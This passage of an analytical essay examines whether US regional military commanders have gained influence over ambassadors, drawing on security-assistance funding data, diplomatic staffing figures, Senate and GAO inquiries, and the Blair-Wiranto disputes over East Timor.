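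Congress instead made the train-and-equip program permanent in 2014, then replaced it in 2016 with section 333 of Title 10, which also absorbed programs for fighting drug trafficking, responding to weapons of mass destruction and securing Jordan's border. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Assistance and Cooperation*, the Senate committee's 2016 bill would have gathered the Defense Department's scattered powers into one chapter and expanded some of them, while the House version would only have gathered them.

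Section 333 is much broader than section 1206. *Appendix 8* of the manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon agency that administers the program, lists nine permitted purposes, including maritime and border security, military intelligence, cyber defense and fighting organized crime. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Foreign security forces*, allows any of a country's "national security forces" to be recipients.

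For fiscal 2024 projects, planning went through these main steps, according to GAO:

1. The regional commands drafted proposals for groups of related projects. Military officers at embassies could suggest ideas.
2. The Pentagon's policy office led reviews of whether the proposals fitted national strategy and were feasible, then drew up a plan for dividing the money.
3. The commands and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency wrote detailed project proposals.
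4. The State Department reviewed the projects and decided whether to concur.
5. The Defense Department notified Congress, which it must do at least 15 days before starting a project.

The regional commands gained influence over the initial planning of projects. Before the fiscal 2020 planning cycle, the chief of mission had to approve a project early on, and embassies regularly generated projects. The Defense Department then dropped the early approval requirement and moved most of the initial planning to the commands, whose officials told GAO that they "owned" the process.

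By law, the State and Defense departments must still plan section 333 projects jointly, and none can go ahead without the secretary of state's concurrence. But State Department officials complained that they saw the detailed proposals late and felt pressure to approve them quickly. Rejecting a finished plan is harder than shaping an early draft, especially when a foreign government may already be expecting the equipment. GAO interviewed staff at five embassies, too few to generalize from. At three of them, the State Department officers who handled military matters had no part in planning the projects, and one reported never having seen a proposal. At the other two, the diplomats did contribute.

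The Defense Department pays the full cost of each project, but not from the commanders' own budgets. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's manual, all the money must come from a department-wide fund that goes to the agency. A project cannot use an individual service's operating money, and State Department military grants cannot help pay for the same item. A commander who wants to equip a foreign coast guard therefore has to persuade Pentagon officials first.

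GAO's figures give the amounts, in millions of dollars, that the department allocated to each command's region. The totals are the sums of the rounded figures.

| Region | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| European Command | 392 | 261 | 297 | 249 | 388 |
| Central Command | 330 | 266 | 190 | 243 | 208 |
| Africa Command | 291 | 202 | 166 | 136 | 146 |
| Indo-Pacific Command | 119 | 183 | 196 | 168 | 227 |
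| Southern Command | 139 | 94 | 110 | 108 | 124 |
| Northern Command | 49 | 36 | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| Worldwide | 44 | 24 | 29 | 57 | 37 |
| **Total** | **1,364** | **1,066** | **1,014** | **983** | **1,154** |

The average under section 333 was about $1.1 billion a year, more than four times the average under section 1206. Some of that increase is not real growth, because section 333 replaced several programs at once and the figures are not adjusted for inflation. But control of the money did change. Programs that former diplomats had wanted the State Department to run now belong permanently to the Defense Department, and regional commands write the first drafts.

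The table gives less support to the idea that commanders keep accumulating resources. The total was lower in 2022 than in 2018. Africa Command's funding fell by half, presumably not at its commander's request, while Indo-Pacific Command's nearly doubled. Defense officials told GAO that their choices were limited by the priorities of the administration and Congress, which sometimes included instructions to spend money on particular countries.

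### Fewer senior diplomats

The State Department gained staff and money after the 1990s. Secretary of State Colin Powell created more than 1,000 diplomatic positions between 2001 and 2004, according to the Center for American Progress, but Iraq, Afghanistan and their neighbors quickly absorbed them, and by 2008 the department was still about 2,400 people short. Later growth was larger. A Hoover Institution essay reported that the diplomatic corps had grown by 50 percent since 2003 and funding for the State Department and the foreign aid agency USAID had risen by 155 percent. It argued that the department's performance was still inadequate, which is closer to Butler's diagnosis than to Priest's.

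Recent losses have been concentrated in the Senior Foreign Service, which CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) describes as the diplomatic equivalent of generals. It had about 1,200 members in January 2025 and 725 by October 2026, a fall of roughly 40 percent. The estimate comes from *Trust is Gone* (2026) by AFSA, the diplomats' union, which blames the Trump administration for layoffs and for forcing senior diplomats out.

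The State Department describes at least some of the change as reform. In August 2026 an official told the Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, that the department wanted to promote people on merit instead of seniority. The department had downgraded about 200 senior overseas positions to widen the pool of candidates, according to *Rubio Puts Merit Over Seniority in Foreign Service Shake-Up* (McKinnon, 2026). The downgraded jobs still exist, and capable younger diplomats may do them well. But downgrading does not replace the experience of the people who left, and foreign governments may care about the rank of the diplomats they deal with.

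The union also surveyed active-duty members in August and September 2026. Of the 1,061 who responded, 72 percent reported heavier workloads because of staff shortages, up from 61 percent a year earlier, and 65 percent said changes since January 2025 had harmed relationships with foreign counterparts. AFSA opposes the administration's changes, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond. The survey covered only AFSA members, so it is better evidence of their views than of foreign officials' views.

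Many embassies also lack an ambassador. An AFSA (2026) tracker showed 109 of 195 ambassadorial positions vacant on May 19, 2026. By October, according to AlterNet's *The surreal reality of Trump's diplomats* (2026), the number had fallen to 92, still nearly half.

Africa was especially short of ambassadors. In July, 41 African countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, had no Senate-confirmed US ambassador, according to Semafor. At the end of September, the Senate confirmed ten career diplomats as ambassadors, seven of them to African countries (Hense, 2026, *10 Career Diplomats Confirmed to Serve as U.S. Ambassadors*). Even after that, Africa Command's commander would probably have been dealing with an acting chief of mission in most of the countries in the command's area of responsibility.

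Former officials told KEYT, a California television station, that in many countries an embassy head who is not a confirmed ambassador may be unable to meet senior members of the government. A visiting four-star officer could then have better access than the embassy, even if the officer's own access has not improved.

But generals do not necessarily take over the work of absent ambassadors. Semafor reported that the administration was often using high-profile envoys to negotiate its most important African deals, including one between Congo and Rwanda. Counting vacancies also does not measure the standing of the ambassadors who do arrive. In 2025 the administration nominated 64 political appointees and only six career diplomats, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). A political appointee may know less about the country than a career diplomat, but a commander could find it much harder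 to overrule one who can telephone the president.

### How the ratio can rise without bigger commands

One could measure the balance between soldiers and diplomats by dividing the number of regional headquarters positions by the number of senior diplomats. The five commands in GAO's count had about 10,100 headquarters positions in 2012. Using that 2012 figure, there were 8.4 positions per senior diplomat with the 1,200 diplomats of January 2025, and 13.9 with the 725 of October 2026.

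The ratio rises by about 66 percent, although both calculations use the same number of headquarters positions. A newer count would change both ratios but not the percentage increase, provided the commands stayed the same size between January 2025 and October 2026. If the commands had cut a fifth of their positions during those months, the ratio would still have risen by about a third. They would have had to cut about 40 percent to keep it level.

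The size of this ratio means very little, because it compares all headquarters jobs, even the most junior, with only the top diplomats. It also leaves out Central Command. But it shows why a growing military advantage does not prove that the military has grown.

Similar ratios probably changed for different reasons in earlier periods. If Priest was right that headquarters had more than doubled since the Cold War while Congress cut money for diplomacy, most of the change in the 1990s came from the commands' growth, and the cuts added to it. In the following decade, the headquarters in GAO's count grew by about half, but so did the diplomatic corps over roughly the same period. The number of headquarters positions per diplomat may therefore have hardly changed, even though the commands added thousands of jobs.

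The 1990s figures are at least compatible with the idea that commanders have influence beyond their assigned job. The recent change does not need this explanation, because the figures would look the same if the commanders had done nothing new and the State Department had only lost its senior people. Staffing figures also cannot show whether commanders then take over the work the diplomats leave.

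### Who controls a commander's money

Commanders have more people and money than diplomats, but the military services control most of what commanders need. *A Budget for the CINCs?* (Smith 1993), a study by an Air Force lieutenant colonel, explains the resulting conflict. Commanders wanted spare parts, munitions and other things they could use in a near-term crisis, while the services, which wrote the budgets, wanted new weapons for the future. The Air Force, for example, had always given low priority to buying chemical protective suits for its aircrews, and it had to rush to get them when troops deployed to face Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

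The Goldwater-Nichols Act was supposed to give the commanders separate funding. Seven years later, Smith found that the Pentagon had not carried out this provision. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had opposed it, although he had argued for more authority for commanders when he was one himself. Special Operations Command was the only command with its own program and budget. Smith still thought the overall balance had become acceptable, because commanders could now take their priorities directly to the secretary of defense.

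Commanders had a small fund for one-off needs, which they at first used mainly for communications equipment. By 2007, according to Senate staff findings reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2007), the Defense Department had obtained authority to use the renamed fund more widely, and commanders were paying for wells, clinics and medical care as well as military exercises. This money probably matters more to a commander's standing abroad than its size suggests because, unlike payroll money, it can fund things a commander can offer during a visit, such as a clinic. Nearly every ambassador the Senate staff interviewed also said that the number of military personnel in their embassy had increased.

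The headquarters still depended on the services for funding two decades after Smith wrote. In 2013 the Army budgeted for the headquarters of Africa, European and Southern Commands, the Navy for Pacific Command, and the Air Force for Central and Northern Commands. The services' budget documents did not list each command's funding separately, according to GAO, so Congress could not easily track changes in a particular commander's resources.

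Larger resources do not guarantee more influence either. In Iraq, Crocker won arguments with Petraeus's staff despite having a tiny fraction of their people. Equipment can also fail to win much gratitude if the recipient cannot use it. A commander who is welcomed when boats arrive might be received less warmly two years later if nobody can repair them. When GAO examined 46 section 333 proposals, 42 did not fully document measurable objectives, the partner's ability to absorb the help, or a plan to sustain it. GAO did not choose the sample to represent all of the more than 900 proposals, but it warned that poor planning could leave partners with assistance they could not use.

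The services' control of money is also a problem for the wider idea, which predicts that regional commanders will have the upper hand over the services. Commanders may well have it abroad. But Smith found that inside the Pentagon, a commander had to compete with each service for influence over that service's units in the region, and that the service had "all the carrots".

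## What official inquiries found in embassies and commands

In June 2006 two senior officials, Philip Zelikow of the State Department and Eric Edelman of the Defense Department, met Senator Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They assured him that their departments were coordinating counterterrorism work well and that ambassadors were exercising their full authority over it. Lugar sent six of his staff abroad to check. The committee published their findings that December as *Embassies as Command Posts in the Anti-Terror Campaign* (2006).

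### Twenty countries after September 11

Lugar's staff visited 20 countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East, along with the headquarters of four combatant commands. They asked what aid the military was supplying, what special operations troops were doing in countries where the United States was not at war, and whether ambassadors could really oversee any of it.

Almost all the ambassadors had more military personnel to oversee than before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The head of one small African embassy thought Americans in uniform might outnumber the civilians within a year. Some of the newcomers did work that had little to do with fighting. Teams of three or four, for example, produced material to counter terrorist propaganda. There were 18 such deployments, and the Pentagon planned to have teams in 30 countries.

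Most ambassadors seemed to know about these activities and to be in charge of them. One ambassador in Africa said he refused programs he objected to. He had recently suspended one military official's permission to be in the country, and the official was gone the next day. In Yemen, the embassy's military cooperation office worked out with the defense ministry what the ministry needed, but the embassy's diplomats and the ambassador had to approve each request before it went to Washington.

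In three embassies, however, the ambassador appeared overwhelmed by the growing military presence and by "insistent requests from combatant commanders". One ambassador had never heard of section 1206, the Defense Department's train-and-equip program, although the host country was receiving money under it. In several embassies, the civilians thought their only role was to review choices that "the military side of the house" had already made.

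Staffing explains some of these differences. The statute cannot, because it was the same for all the ambassadors. Embassies with a USAID office were far better at reviewing the military's humanitarian projects than embassies without one. The ambassador in Thailand found it useful to have a deputy who had previously specialized in military affairs. Another ambassador said the military's programs were becoming harder to manage because the military had so much more money and staff and was so energetic in thinking up new ones. All this fits Priest and Butler's shared explanation that the military fills a gap left by diplomats.

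During the visits, Lugar's staff also found rules that are not in any statute. One ambassador told them that anyone in the country works for the ambassador, and that people who think otherwise do not get clearance to enter. The law makes an exception for a regional commander's troops, but an officer who believes the ambassador can send him home will probably defer to the ambassador anyway.

The Defense and State Departments also disagreed on the rules. Under Defense Department guidelines, the secretary of defense approved any action against terrorists in a country, and the military "coordinated" it with the ambassador. The State Department held that ambassadors had full authority over everything the US government did there. Some ambassadors, but not all, had signed agreements with the regional commander about who decided what.

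Ambassadors could still prevail over the military, even when they learned of a program late. At least one embassy did not learn that its host country would receive aid under a counterterrorism program for the Sahara until well after the president had announced it. The ambassador objected and prevailed. In written answers to the committee, the administration said that this was how the system should work, and that the ambassador's view would prevail if a commander thought a section 1206 project was urgent but the ambassador had doubts. This power was of little use, however, to an ambassador who did not know that a program existed.

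An ambassador complained that he was becoming less effective with foreign officials because they were "following the money", which was going to special operations forces and intelligence. If he was right, foreign officials were treating those forces as representatives of the United States in his place, although nobody had assigned them that role.

That was only one ambassador's view, though, and Lugar's staff found no sign that host governments believed the military dominated US policy in their countries. A larger military presence sometimes made people suspicious. When a military team went to northern Uganda to build wells and schools, local aid groups wondered whether it had come to take sides in the region's conflict. Similar teams had to leave part of Ethiopia near the Somali border because of Ethiopian fears that they would provoke fighting.

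### More power for ambassadors

The staff recommended making ambassadors responsible for approving every military-related program in their countries. They wanted written agreements with the regional commands letting the ambassador approve, monitor and, if necessary, end any special forces mission. A single agreement between the secretaries of state and defense could do the same worldwide. The staff also wanted the Senate to insist on better-qualified ambassadors and hold them accountable for avoidable setbacks.

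The other recommendations concerned money. The staff wanted all security assistance under the secretary of state's authority, but Congress later did the opposite. The staff also urged Congress to give the civilian agencies at least what the president requested. Military spending was then 12 times spending on diplomacy and civilian foreign aid.

Lugar's staff had some reason to favor the State Department, because their committee oversees it. But they were Republicans reporting on a Republican administration, so they probably did not exaggerate its problems for partisan reasons. Their choice of countries is a more serious limitation. More than half of the countries they visited were receiving section 1206 aid (11 of the 14 that received it), while 154 US posts were receiving foreign assistance of some kind.

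The three overwhelmed ambassadors made up 15 percent of the sample, but that rate should not be applied to ambassadors worldwide, because those in quieter countries had less military activity to control. The choice of countries also strengthens the more reassuring finding that most of these ambassadors were coping, since they served where military activity was unusually high. The sample did not, however, include Iraq or Afghanistan, where it was highest.

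### Plan first, consult later

Several of the diplomats whom Lugar's staff interviewed said they would welcome a separate command for Africa, because it might give the military more expertise in the region's politics and languages. George W. Bush ordered the creation of such a command less than two months after the report appeared.

The Defense Department originally wanted about a quarter of Africa Command's headquarters staff, roughly 125 people, to come from other agencies. GAO's *Defense Management* (2009), an audit of how the Pentagon set up the command, reports that the target fell to 52 and that only 13 people had arrived by October 2008, in a headquarters with 1,356 authorized positions. The Pentagon asked the State Department for 13 people in addition to the two it had already sent. But it had set the number without consulting the department, which was short of a quarter of its mid-level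 staff and did not expect to be able to help.

Some State Department officials told GAO that they feared Africa Command would take the lead in US activities across the continent. After critics outside the command objected, the Pentagon stopped presenting it as a new way of combining the whole government's work and emphasized ordinary military tasks, such as exercises with African armies. The State Department and several African governments also had concerns about putting the headquarters in Africa, so the Pentagon reconsidered and kept it in Stuttgart, Germany, for the time being.

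GAO's *Defense Management* (2010) examined how Africa Command made its plans. GAO compared the command's strategy with the plans of 12 embassies, gathered views from 22 embassies and observed two of the command's activities in depth. Officials from several agencies said that the command tended to plan activities first and bring in its civilian partners afterward. One official said the embassies' role at the annual planning conference was to tell the command which of its proposals they lacked the resources to accommodate.

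The command disagreed, saying that the State Department significantly influenced its planning and that embassies' deputy chiefs had time to speak at the November 2009 conference. Officials from other agencies agreed that this conference was better than earlier ones, and that the officers seemed genuinely interested in what embassies knew about African politics.

The two activities GAO observed show how much the timing mattered. In one, Navy ships visited African ports to train local forces. The embassy in Ghana had not received details of a visit by the USS *Nashville* before the ship arrived, and the training offered did not meet the Ghanaian navy's needs. The embassy had to help put together a new training plan quickly.

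The other was Natural Fire 10, a 2009 exercise in Uganda that included practice for an influenza pandemic. USAID signed an agreement with the Defense Department before planning began, joined the first discussions, and paid for civilians to take part. A USAID official working at the command said the pandemic portion was designed more like a USAID activity than a military one. This is good evidence that civilians changed what a command did, but they had been invited early and had their own money.

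GAO also found that members of the command's task force in Djibouti sometimes took ideas directly to government ministries, although the US embassy was supposed to make the first contact. This looks like a small-scale version of what critics mean by a proconsul. The auditors attributed it to ignorance of the procedure, which is plausible, since many of the command's staff had little experience of working with embassies. The effect on the embassy may still have been much the same as if they had bypassed it deliberately.

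In Liberia, the ambassador wanted control of the military personnel who were helping to reform the country's security forces, while the command wanted to share it. They eventually agreed to share authority over personnel who would be living there semipermanently.

GAO's audit has some of the same bias as the Senate inquiry, because the auditors sought out embassies involved in Africa Command's activities. They also chose the two activities partly because other agencies and foreign partners had a large role in them. The examples show how consultation could fail or succeed, but not how often each happened. The command had also been fully operational for less than two years, so some of the problems may have been typical of a new organization.

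### Diplomats on the commander's staff

If commands plan before they consult embassies, an obvious remedy is to put diplomats where the planning happens. The oldest version is the political adviser, a senior diplomat on the commander's staff, such as Pope under Zinni. Advisers can tell a commander how a foreign government is likely to react or arrange a meeting with the right ambassador, but they cannot veto a plan. A good adviser may still have a lot of influence, though this depends almost entirely on whether the commander listens. That makes it hard to separate the effect of the post from the effect of the two personalities.

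Commands also set up joint interagency coordination groups, which brought officials from several agencies onto the staff but had even less independence. In written answers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the administration called the groups advisory and said that ambassadors had no direct relationship with them. Group members could discuss plans or policy with an embassy only if the commander directed or permitted it.

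Africa Command went further by making a diplomat one of its two deputies. U.S. Africa Command (2007) announced that Ambassador Mary Carlin Yates and a Navy admiral would serve as "co-deputies", but their powers differed. Yates was deputy to the commander for civil-military activities. A Pentagon official explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Evolving* that the civilian deputy would not be in the military chain of command. Yates therefore could not have ordered troops into or out of a country.

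By 2010, according to GAO, the civilian deputy was in charge of the command's outreach and sometimes chaired staff meetings. The chair can make sure an embassy's objection is heard, but the commander can still overrule it.

In June 2010, the command's headquarters had 27 officials from other agencies, about 2 percent of its staff. Only five came from the State Department. Some of the officials said they had to insert themselves into meetings to influence decisions. One, from the Transportation Security Administration, had to choose which of the command's departments to join because nobody had decided where he should work. Another started in a department unrelated to his skills. Several said a tour at the command would not help their careers when they returned to their agencies, so there was little reason to volunteer.

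GAO was assessing whether Africa Command made good use of these people, which is slightly different from whether they changed its decisions. The pandemic exercise, GAO's clearest example of changed plans, depended on an agreement between two agencies as well as on having civilians at headquarters. The command's own review in 2009 similarly found that the embedded officials wanted to develop new programs but felt that their military colleagues did not expect them to.

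Southern Command had a better reputation. Observers told GAO that its planning with other agencies was mature. The command had also named a civilian agency to lead work on each of its security objectives for the region. This probably gave civilians more influence than a few extra posts at headquarters would have, because it made them responsible for part of the plan from the start.

The title of Southern Command's senior diplomat has since become more modest. The post was vacant in October 2016, according to the command's *Leadership/Staff* page. In 2017 Liliana Ayalde became both civilian deputy to the commander and foreign policy adviser, according to the command's *Former U.S. Ambassador Assumes Civilian Deputy Role at SOUTHCOM*. The diplomat who took over in June 2025 is only a foreign policy adviser, according to its *Amb. Stephanie Syptak-Ramnath*. Her duties still include leading the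 command's relationship with the State Department and embassies, so the new title may have made little practical difference. Africa Command still listed a civilian deputy among its leaders in May 2025, separately from the deputy commander.

### A diplomat equal to the commander

A more ambitious proposal would give the State Department regional chiefs equal in rank to the military commanders. Each would be responsible for relations with a whole region and could take an ambassador's objection straight to the regional commander, which might resolve it without involving the secretaries of state and defense.

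For this to work, the chief would need authority over the region's ambassadors, or at least the right to speak for them. The main drawback is that ambassadors represent the president, and this would place a superior between them and Washington. Foreign leaders might also save important business for the regional chief, which would weaken ambassadors much as a commander's visits supposedly do. Even with a high rank, a regional chief with a small budget might have little influence if foreign officials really do respond to money.

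Lugar's staff had made a milder suggestion, that the secretary of state expand a series of regional meetings on terrorism where ambassadors, assistant secretaries and the combatant commands worked out a common approach. This would have given diplomats a regional forum without putting anyone in charge of the ambassadors.

*We Need More Than Just a Command Shakeup in the U.S. Military*, a Cipher Brief opinion article about the plan to merge several regional commands, argues that a commander with a larger region will find it harder to maintain relationships there. It therefore proposes making the foreign policy adviser a true deputy and giving each command both civilian and military leaders.

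Dual leadership would be difficult to fit into the existing chain of command. Either the civilian leader would stay outside that chain, as at Africa Command, or Congress would have to change it. The proposal could also strengthen the commands at the State Department's expense. The article also proposes placing officials from the Treasury, the FBI and other agencies at each headquarters, so that the command has more to offer or withhold in its dealings with foreign governments. An ambassador might then have even more reason to worry that the host government would rather talk to the command.

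### New military bodies in the Americas

The military has recently created two headquarters for the Western Hemisphere, and neither has dual leadership. In December 2025, the Army set up a single command to serve both Northern Command and Southern Command, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army activates Western Hemisphere Command in historic transition ceremony* (2025). Peralta reported that a four-star general leads the command, which replaced several headquarters. An interviewee told Price (2025) that a two-star officer gets less respect in a meeting of four-stars, and that rank matters for "your access, your leverage and your influence". If that is right, the reorganization has given Latin American armies another influential American to deal with, although this general is not a regional commander.

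On August 4, 2026, the head of Southern Command, General Francis Donovan, activated Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere. It replaced Operation Southern Spear, the campaign of strikes on alleged drug boats, and has a broader mission, according to Navy Times' *SOUTHCOM replaces Southern Spear with Western Hemisphere task force targeting criminal networks* (2026). The task force directs operations against drug cartels, shares intelligence, trains with foreign forces and can help after disasters.

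The task force works with the Americas Counter Cartel Coalition, a US-led group formed in March 2026 that had 18 partner nations when the task force began. U.S. Southern Command reported that Colombia joined later in August and offered to host a headquarters or hub for it.

The announcement by U.S. Southern Command (2026) names a Marine general, Kevin Jarrard, as the task force's commander and mentions no post for a diplomat. It does describe the command's approach as "whole-of-government", and Jarrard had just led the military's support for State Department relief work after earthquakes in Venezuela. This omission is weak evidence that the military has shut diplomats out, because an operational task force is an unlikely place for an ambassador and Southern Command still has its foreign policy adviser at the headquarters above the task force.

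Diplomats have had at least some part in winning foreign support. Defense One's *New US security entities hint at more Latin American operations* describes both diplomats and senior Southern Command officials seeking the region's consent to a larger US role, possibly including American troops inside partner countries. On August 12, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Colombia, Honduras and Guatemala had approved US participation in joint operations against criminal groups. Although Hegseth announced the agreements, the US embassies in those countries may well have done much of the negotiating.

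## Disputes that show who prevailed

The dispute over Indonesia in 1999 and 2000 is a better test of influence than the Latin American agreements, because the commander and the diplomats clearly disagreed. Blair, the head of Pacific Command, wanted to keep working with the Indonesian armed forces, while the State Department wanted to put more pressure on them. Cables, interviews and Senate testimony document much of the dispute, although people still disagree about what Blair did at the first important meeting.

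### What Blair told Wiranto

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975. In January 1999 Indonesia's new president, B. J. Habibie, offered the territory a choice between autonomy and separation. The Indonesian military was arming local militias to stop a vote for independence, and American officials knew it. Davidson (2019), in *US knew Indonesia intended to stop East Timorese independence*, described declassified intelligence reports from that February and March. According to one, General Wiranto, the head of the armed forces, had decided to give the militias hundreds of weapons.

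On April 6 militiamen killed dozens of people at a church in the town of Liquica. Blair met Wiranto two days later. According to Priest, the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, had sent Blair to warn Wiranto to stop the violence.

The US military attaché in Jakarta wrote a classified cable about the meeting, and that September the journalist Allan Nairn quoted several passages from it in *US Complicity in Timor*. Blair told Wiranto that he looked forward to the army's return to its "proper role as a leader in the region". He invited Wiranto to Hawaii and said he expected approval for a small team to train police and some soldiers in crowd control. In the only passage about militias, Wiranto promised to disarm one militia force at the same time as the independence fighters. Blair replied that, fairly or not, the world would judge Indonesia's reforms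 by East Timor.

Nairn concluded that Blair had done the opposite of what he was sent to do. He also reported that the State Department had a written assurance that only police would receive the crowd-control training. According to Nairn, when the department learned what Blair had said, it sent Ambassador Stapleton Roy an "eyes only" cable in which it called Blair's conduct unacceptable and asked for a correction. Nairn also had the official report of an April 18 telephone call between Blair and Wiranto, and wrote that Blair again failed to demand an end to the militias.

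The April meeting is better documented than the correction. A year after Nairn, Priest gave a similar account of the meeting, based on officials who had reviewed a cable about it. She and Nairn probably relied on the same cable, so their accounts confirm its contents but do not independently confirm the conversation. Nairn is the only original source for the State Department's corrective cable, which he described without quoting. Priest also reported that in the days after the meeting Blair complained to Wiranto about the Liquica killings, a complaint Nairn did not mention. Both accounts may be right, since Blair could have complained about a massacre without demanding that Wiranto disband the militias.

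If Nairn was right about both cables, the episode is strong evidence that a commander could change a policy while delivering it. The White House presumably sent Blair because Wiranto was more likely to listen to a fellow officer, but sending him also let him choose the tone. The State Department was able to have Blair call Wiranto within ten days, but apparently could not make him say what it wanted.

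The effect on East Timor is harder to judge. Indonesian officers told Nairn that they took the meeting as permission to continue. But the military had been arming the militias for months and may well have continued whatever Blair said.

### The September meeting

East Timor voted for independence on August 30, and the militias responded with a campaign of killing and burning. Blair met Wiranto again on September 9, the day Bill Clinton suspended military relations with Indonesia. Roy reported the meeting in a State Department cable, *CINCPAC Meeting with General Wiranto* (1999), which the government later declassified in part. CINCPAC was the abbreviation for Blair's title.

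Blair spent 40 minutes alone with Wiranto and left him two pages of talking points. He told Wiranto that the Indonesian armed forces had failed to keep order as they had agreed to, that worse violence could irrevocably damage relations with the United States, and that Indonesia should let in a multinational force. He spoke "as a friend" and assured Wiranto that the United States did not want Indonesia to break up. Priest reported that Blair had asked to see Wiranto alone and that he also told him the United States was cutting military ties. That statement is not in the released text, but it may be in the parts the government withheld.

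This time there was no sign of a dispute with the ambassador. Blair was delivering a written message from Washington, and he briefed Roy before leaving. Indonesia soon accepted the multinational force, but Blair was only one of several people pressing it to do so. The US Embassy in Jakarta's *SECDEF Call on General Wiranto* (1999), a cable about Wiranto's September 30 meeting with Defense Secretary William Cohen, records Wiranto mentioning that he had heard from two other American generals and received a team from the UN Security Council.

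Clinton Fernandes, an Australian political scientist, told Davidson that the State Department's warnings had carried no practical consequences while the Pentagon followed a separate policy. In his view, Indonesia changed course when Cohen stepped in. His account supports the claim that foreign officers pay more attention to the American military than to American diplomats. It is weaker support for the idea that regional commanders act as proconsuls, because Cohen was a civilian and Blair's boss.

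### Blair's answer to the accusations

Blair had an early chance to respond to Nairn. Scoop's *Pacific Commander Talks US Relations With The TNI* (1999) reproduces a September 24 Pentagon briefing where a reporter asked him whether his private message had been softer than his public one. Blair said he had consistently told the Indonesians that professional behavior would bring better relations and that continued abuses would leave them isolated. But he refused to describe "what was said between two people in a room".

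He gave a fuller defense in January 2009, after Barack Obama nominated him to be director of national intelligence. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the accusations were "flat wrong". He said he had argued for his own views inside the government but had always given the Indonesians the government's position. He also said that the ambassador had attended all his meetings and calls with Indonesian leaders.

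ETAN, a group that campaigns for human rights in East Timor and Indonesia, includes Blair's written answers in its *response to Admiral Dennis Blair's Statements to the Senate Select Committee*. In those answers, Blair recalled pointing to a television and telling a senior Indonesian officer that the pictures proved troops were not following the humane orders the officer claimed to have given.

Two parts of this defense are wrong. Roy's cable shows that the ambassador was not in the room on September 9. Blair testified that the accusations arose only after he left active duty in 2002, but in 1999 he had answered a question about Nairn's article. These may be honest mistakes, since he was recalling events from almost ten years earlier and wrote that he no longer had the documents. They do not prove that he ignored his instructions in April, but they make his memory a poor substitute for the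 reporting cables, which Senator Ron Wyden asked to see.

On the eve of the hearing, Nairn separately charged in *US Intel Nominee Lied About 99 Massacre* that Blair had lied when he said he had not known of the Liquica killings before he met Wiranto. Priest had written that Blair learned of them during the following week. ETAN pointed out that newspapers had already reported the attack, and that an East Timorese bishop had held a press conference about it the day before the meeting. Blair therefore quite likely knew, but this is an inference from the news coverage.

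Blair got the job despite the accusations. In *Blair Nomination*, Senator Russ Feingold (2009) supported him and said Blair had helped clarify his own role, but still disagreed with him about working with the Indonesian military.

### The visit that Gelbard opposed

The dispute over Blair's April 2000 trip to Jakarta is easier to follow because Priest interviewed both sides. Blair wanted to be the first high-ranking American officer to visit since the suspension. Robert Gelbard, who had replaced Roy as ambassador, thought the visit was premature and took the unusual step of cabling his opposition to the State Department. He wrote that militia violence was rising again and that the Indonesian armed forces would not let him fly his own plane to look at other troubled provinces. He later told Priest that the United States should not seem "more eager than they are".

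Congress had set conditions for restoring military ties, including the prosecution of soldiers and militiamen and the safe return of refugees, but it left the administration to decide when Indonesia had met them. Neither Blair nor Gelbard could settle the matter, so it went to a committee of deputies from the National Security Council, the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the military's Joint Staff. Cohen's civilian advisers and the Joint Staff strongly favored the trip, and the State Department opposed it. After several meetings the committee sided with Blair, but required him to make the conditions clear to the Indonesians.

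Priest called the decision a diplomatic triumph for Blair. It was a defeat for Gelbard, and even the American defense attaché in Jakarta had recommended a delay. But Blair won through the government's procedure for such disputes, with help from senior civilians at the Pentagon. His staff warned him that Washington might still cancel the trip before he got past Singapore.

Gelbard had more control over the visit itself. He changed Blair's schedule, ruled out a meeting with the Indonesian defense minister, and went with him to see the military leaders. When one general dismissed East Timor as a past issue, Blair told him that the army had behaved unprofessionally and that there had to be trials, which surprised and delighted Gelbard. Blair also kept to the conditions in public. He told reporters in Jakarta that military ties were not ready to resume, and that this was a decision for the government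 and not "the armed forces operating independently", according to USINFO's *Adm. Blair Briefing on Security Issues in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2000).

The two men then wrote a joint cable proposing to resume work with Indonesia's navy, marines and air force, but not yet with its powerful army. The deputies approved the plan in May, but by the end of the summer it was on hold because army-supported violence had increased again.

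In 2009 Feingold asked Blair whether he had bypassed Ambassador Gelbard to get to Jakarta, and whether Gelbard had opposed the trip. Blair said the account was inaccurate and that he had made recommendations and then followed the government's decision. This fairly answers the accusation that he bypassed the government, but it does not address Gelbard's opposition, which Gelbard himself had described to Priest.

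Blair's plans for the wider region are better evidence of a commander's independence. He wanted Asian countries to form what he called "security communities", with joint exercises and agreements on disarmament. The State and Defense Departments initially opposed the idea. Priest reported that when Blair's staff told him so, he replied "Got it" and went ahead, and that the idea later began to influence US policy. Blair was promoting a regional policy that his own department had not wanted, which is close to having influence beyond his assigned job. But Priest did not describe any order to stop, so this is not a case of a commander defying his civilian superiors.

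### Clark's early replacement

If commanders had escaped civilian control, presidents and defense secretaries would find it hard to overrule or remove them. General Wesley Clark's case is a useful test because he had just won a war. As the head of European Command and NATO's supreme commander in Europe, he led the 1999 air campaign that forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo. In late July, about seven weeks after the bombing stopped, he learned he would have to leave his post early.

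During the war, Clark had wanted to prepare a ground invasion in case the bombing failed, but Clinton had not approved one and several allies were reluctant. *Wesley Clark's War* (2001), a hostile review of Clark's memoir in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how his superiors tried to restrain him. Cohen ordered him at a NATO summit in April to say nothing about ground troops. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that if anyone was going to sell the option, "it will be sold by the President, not by you".

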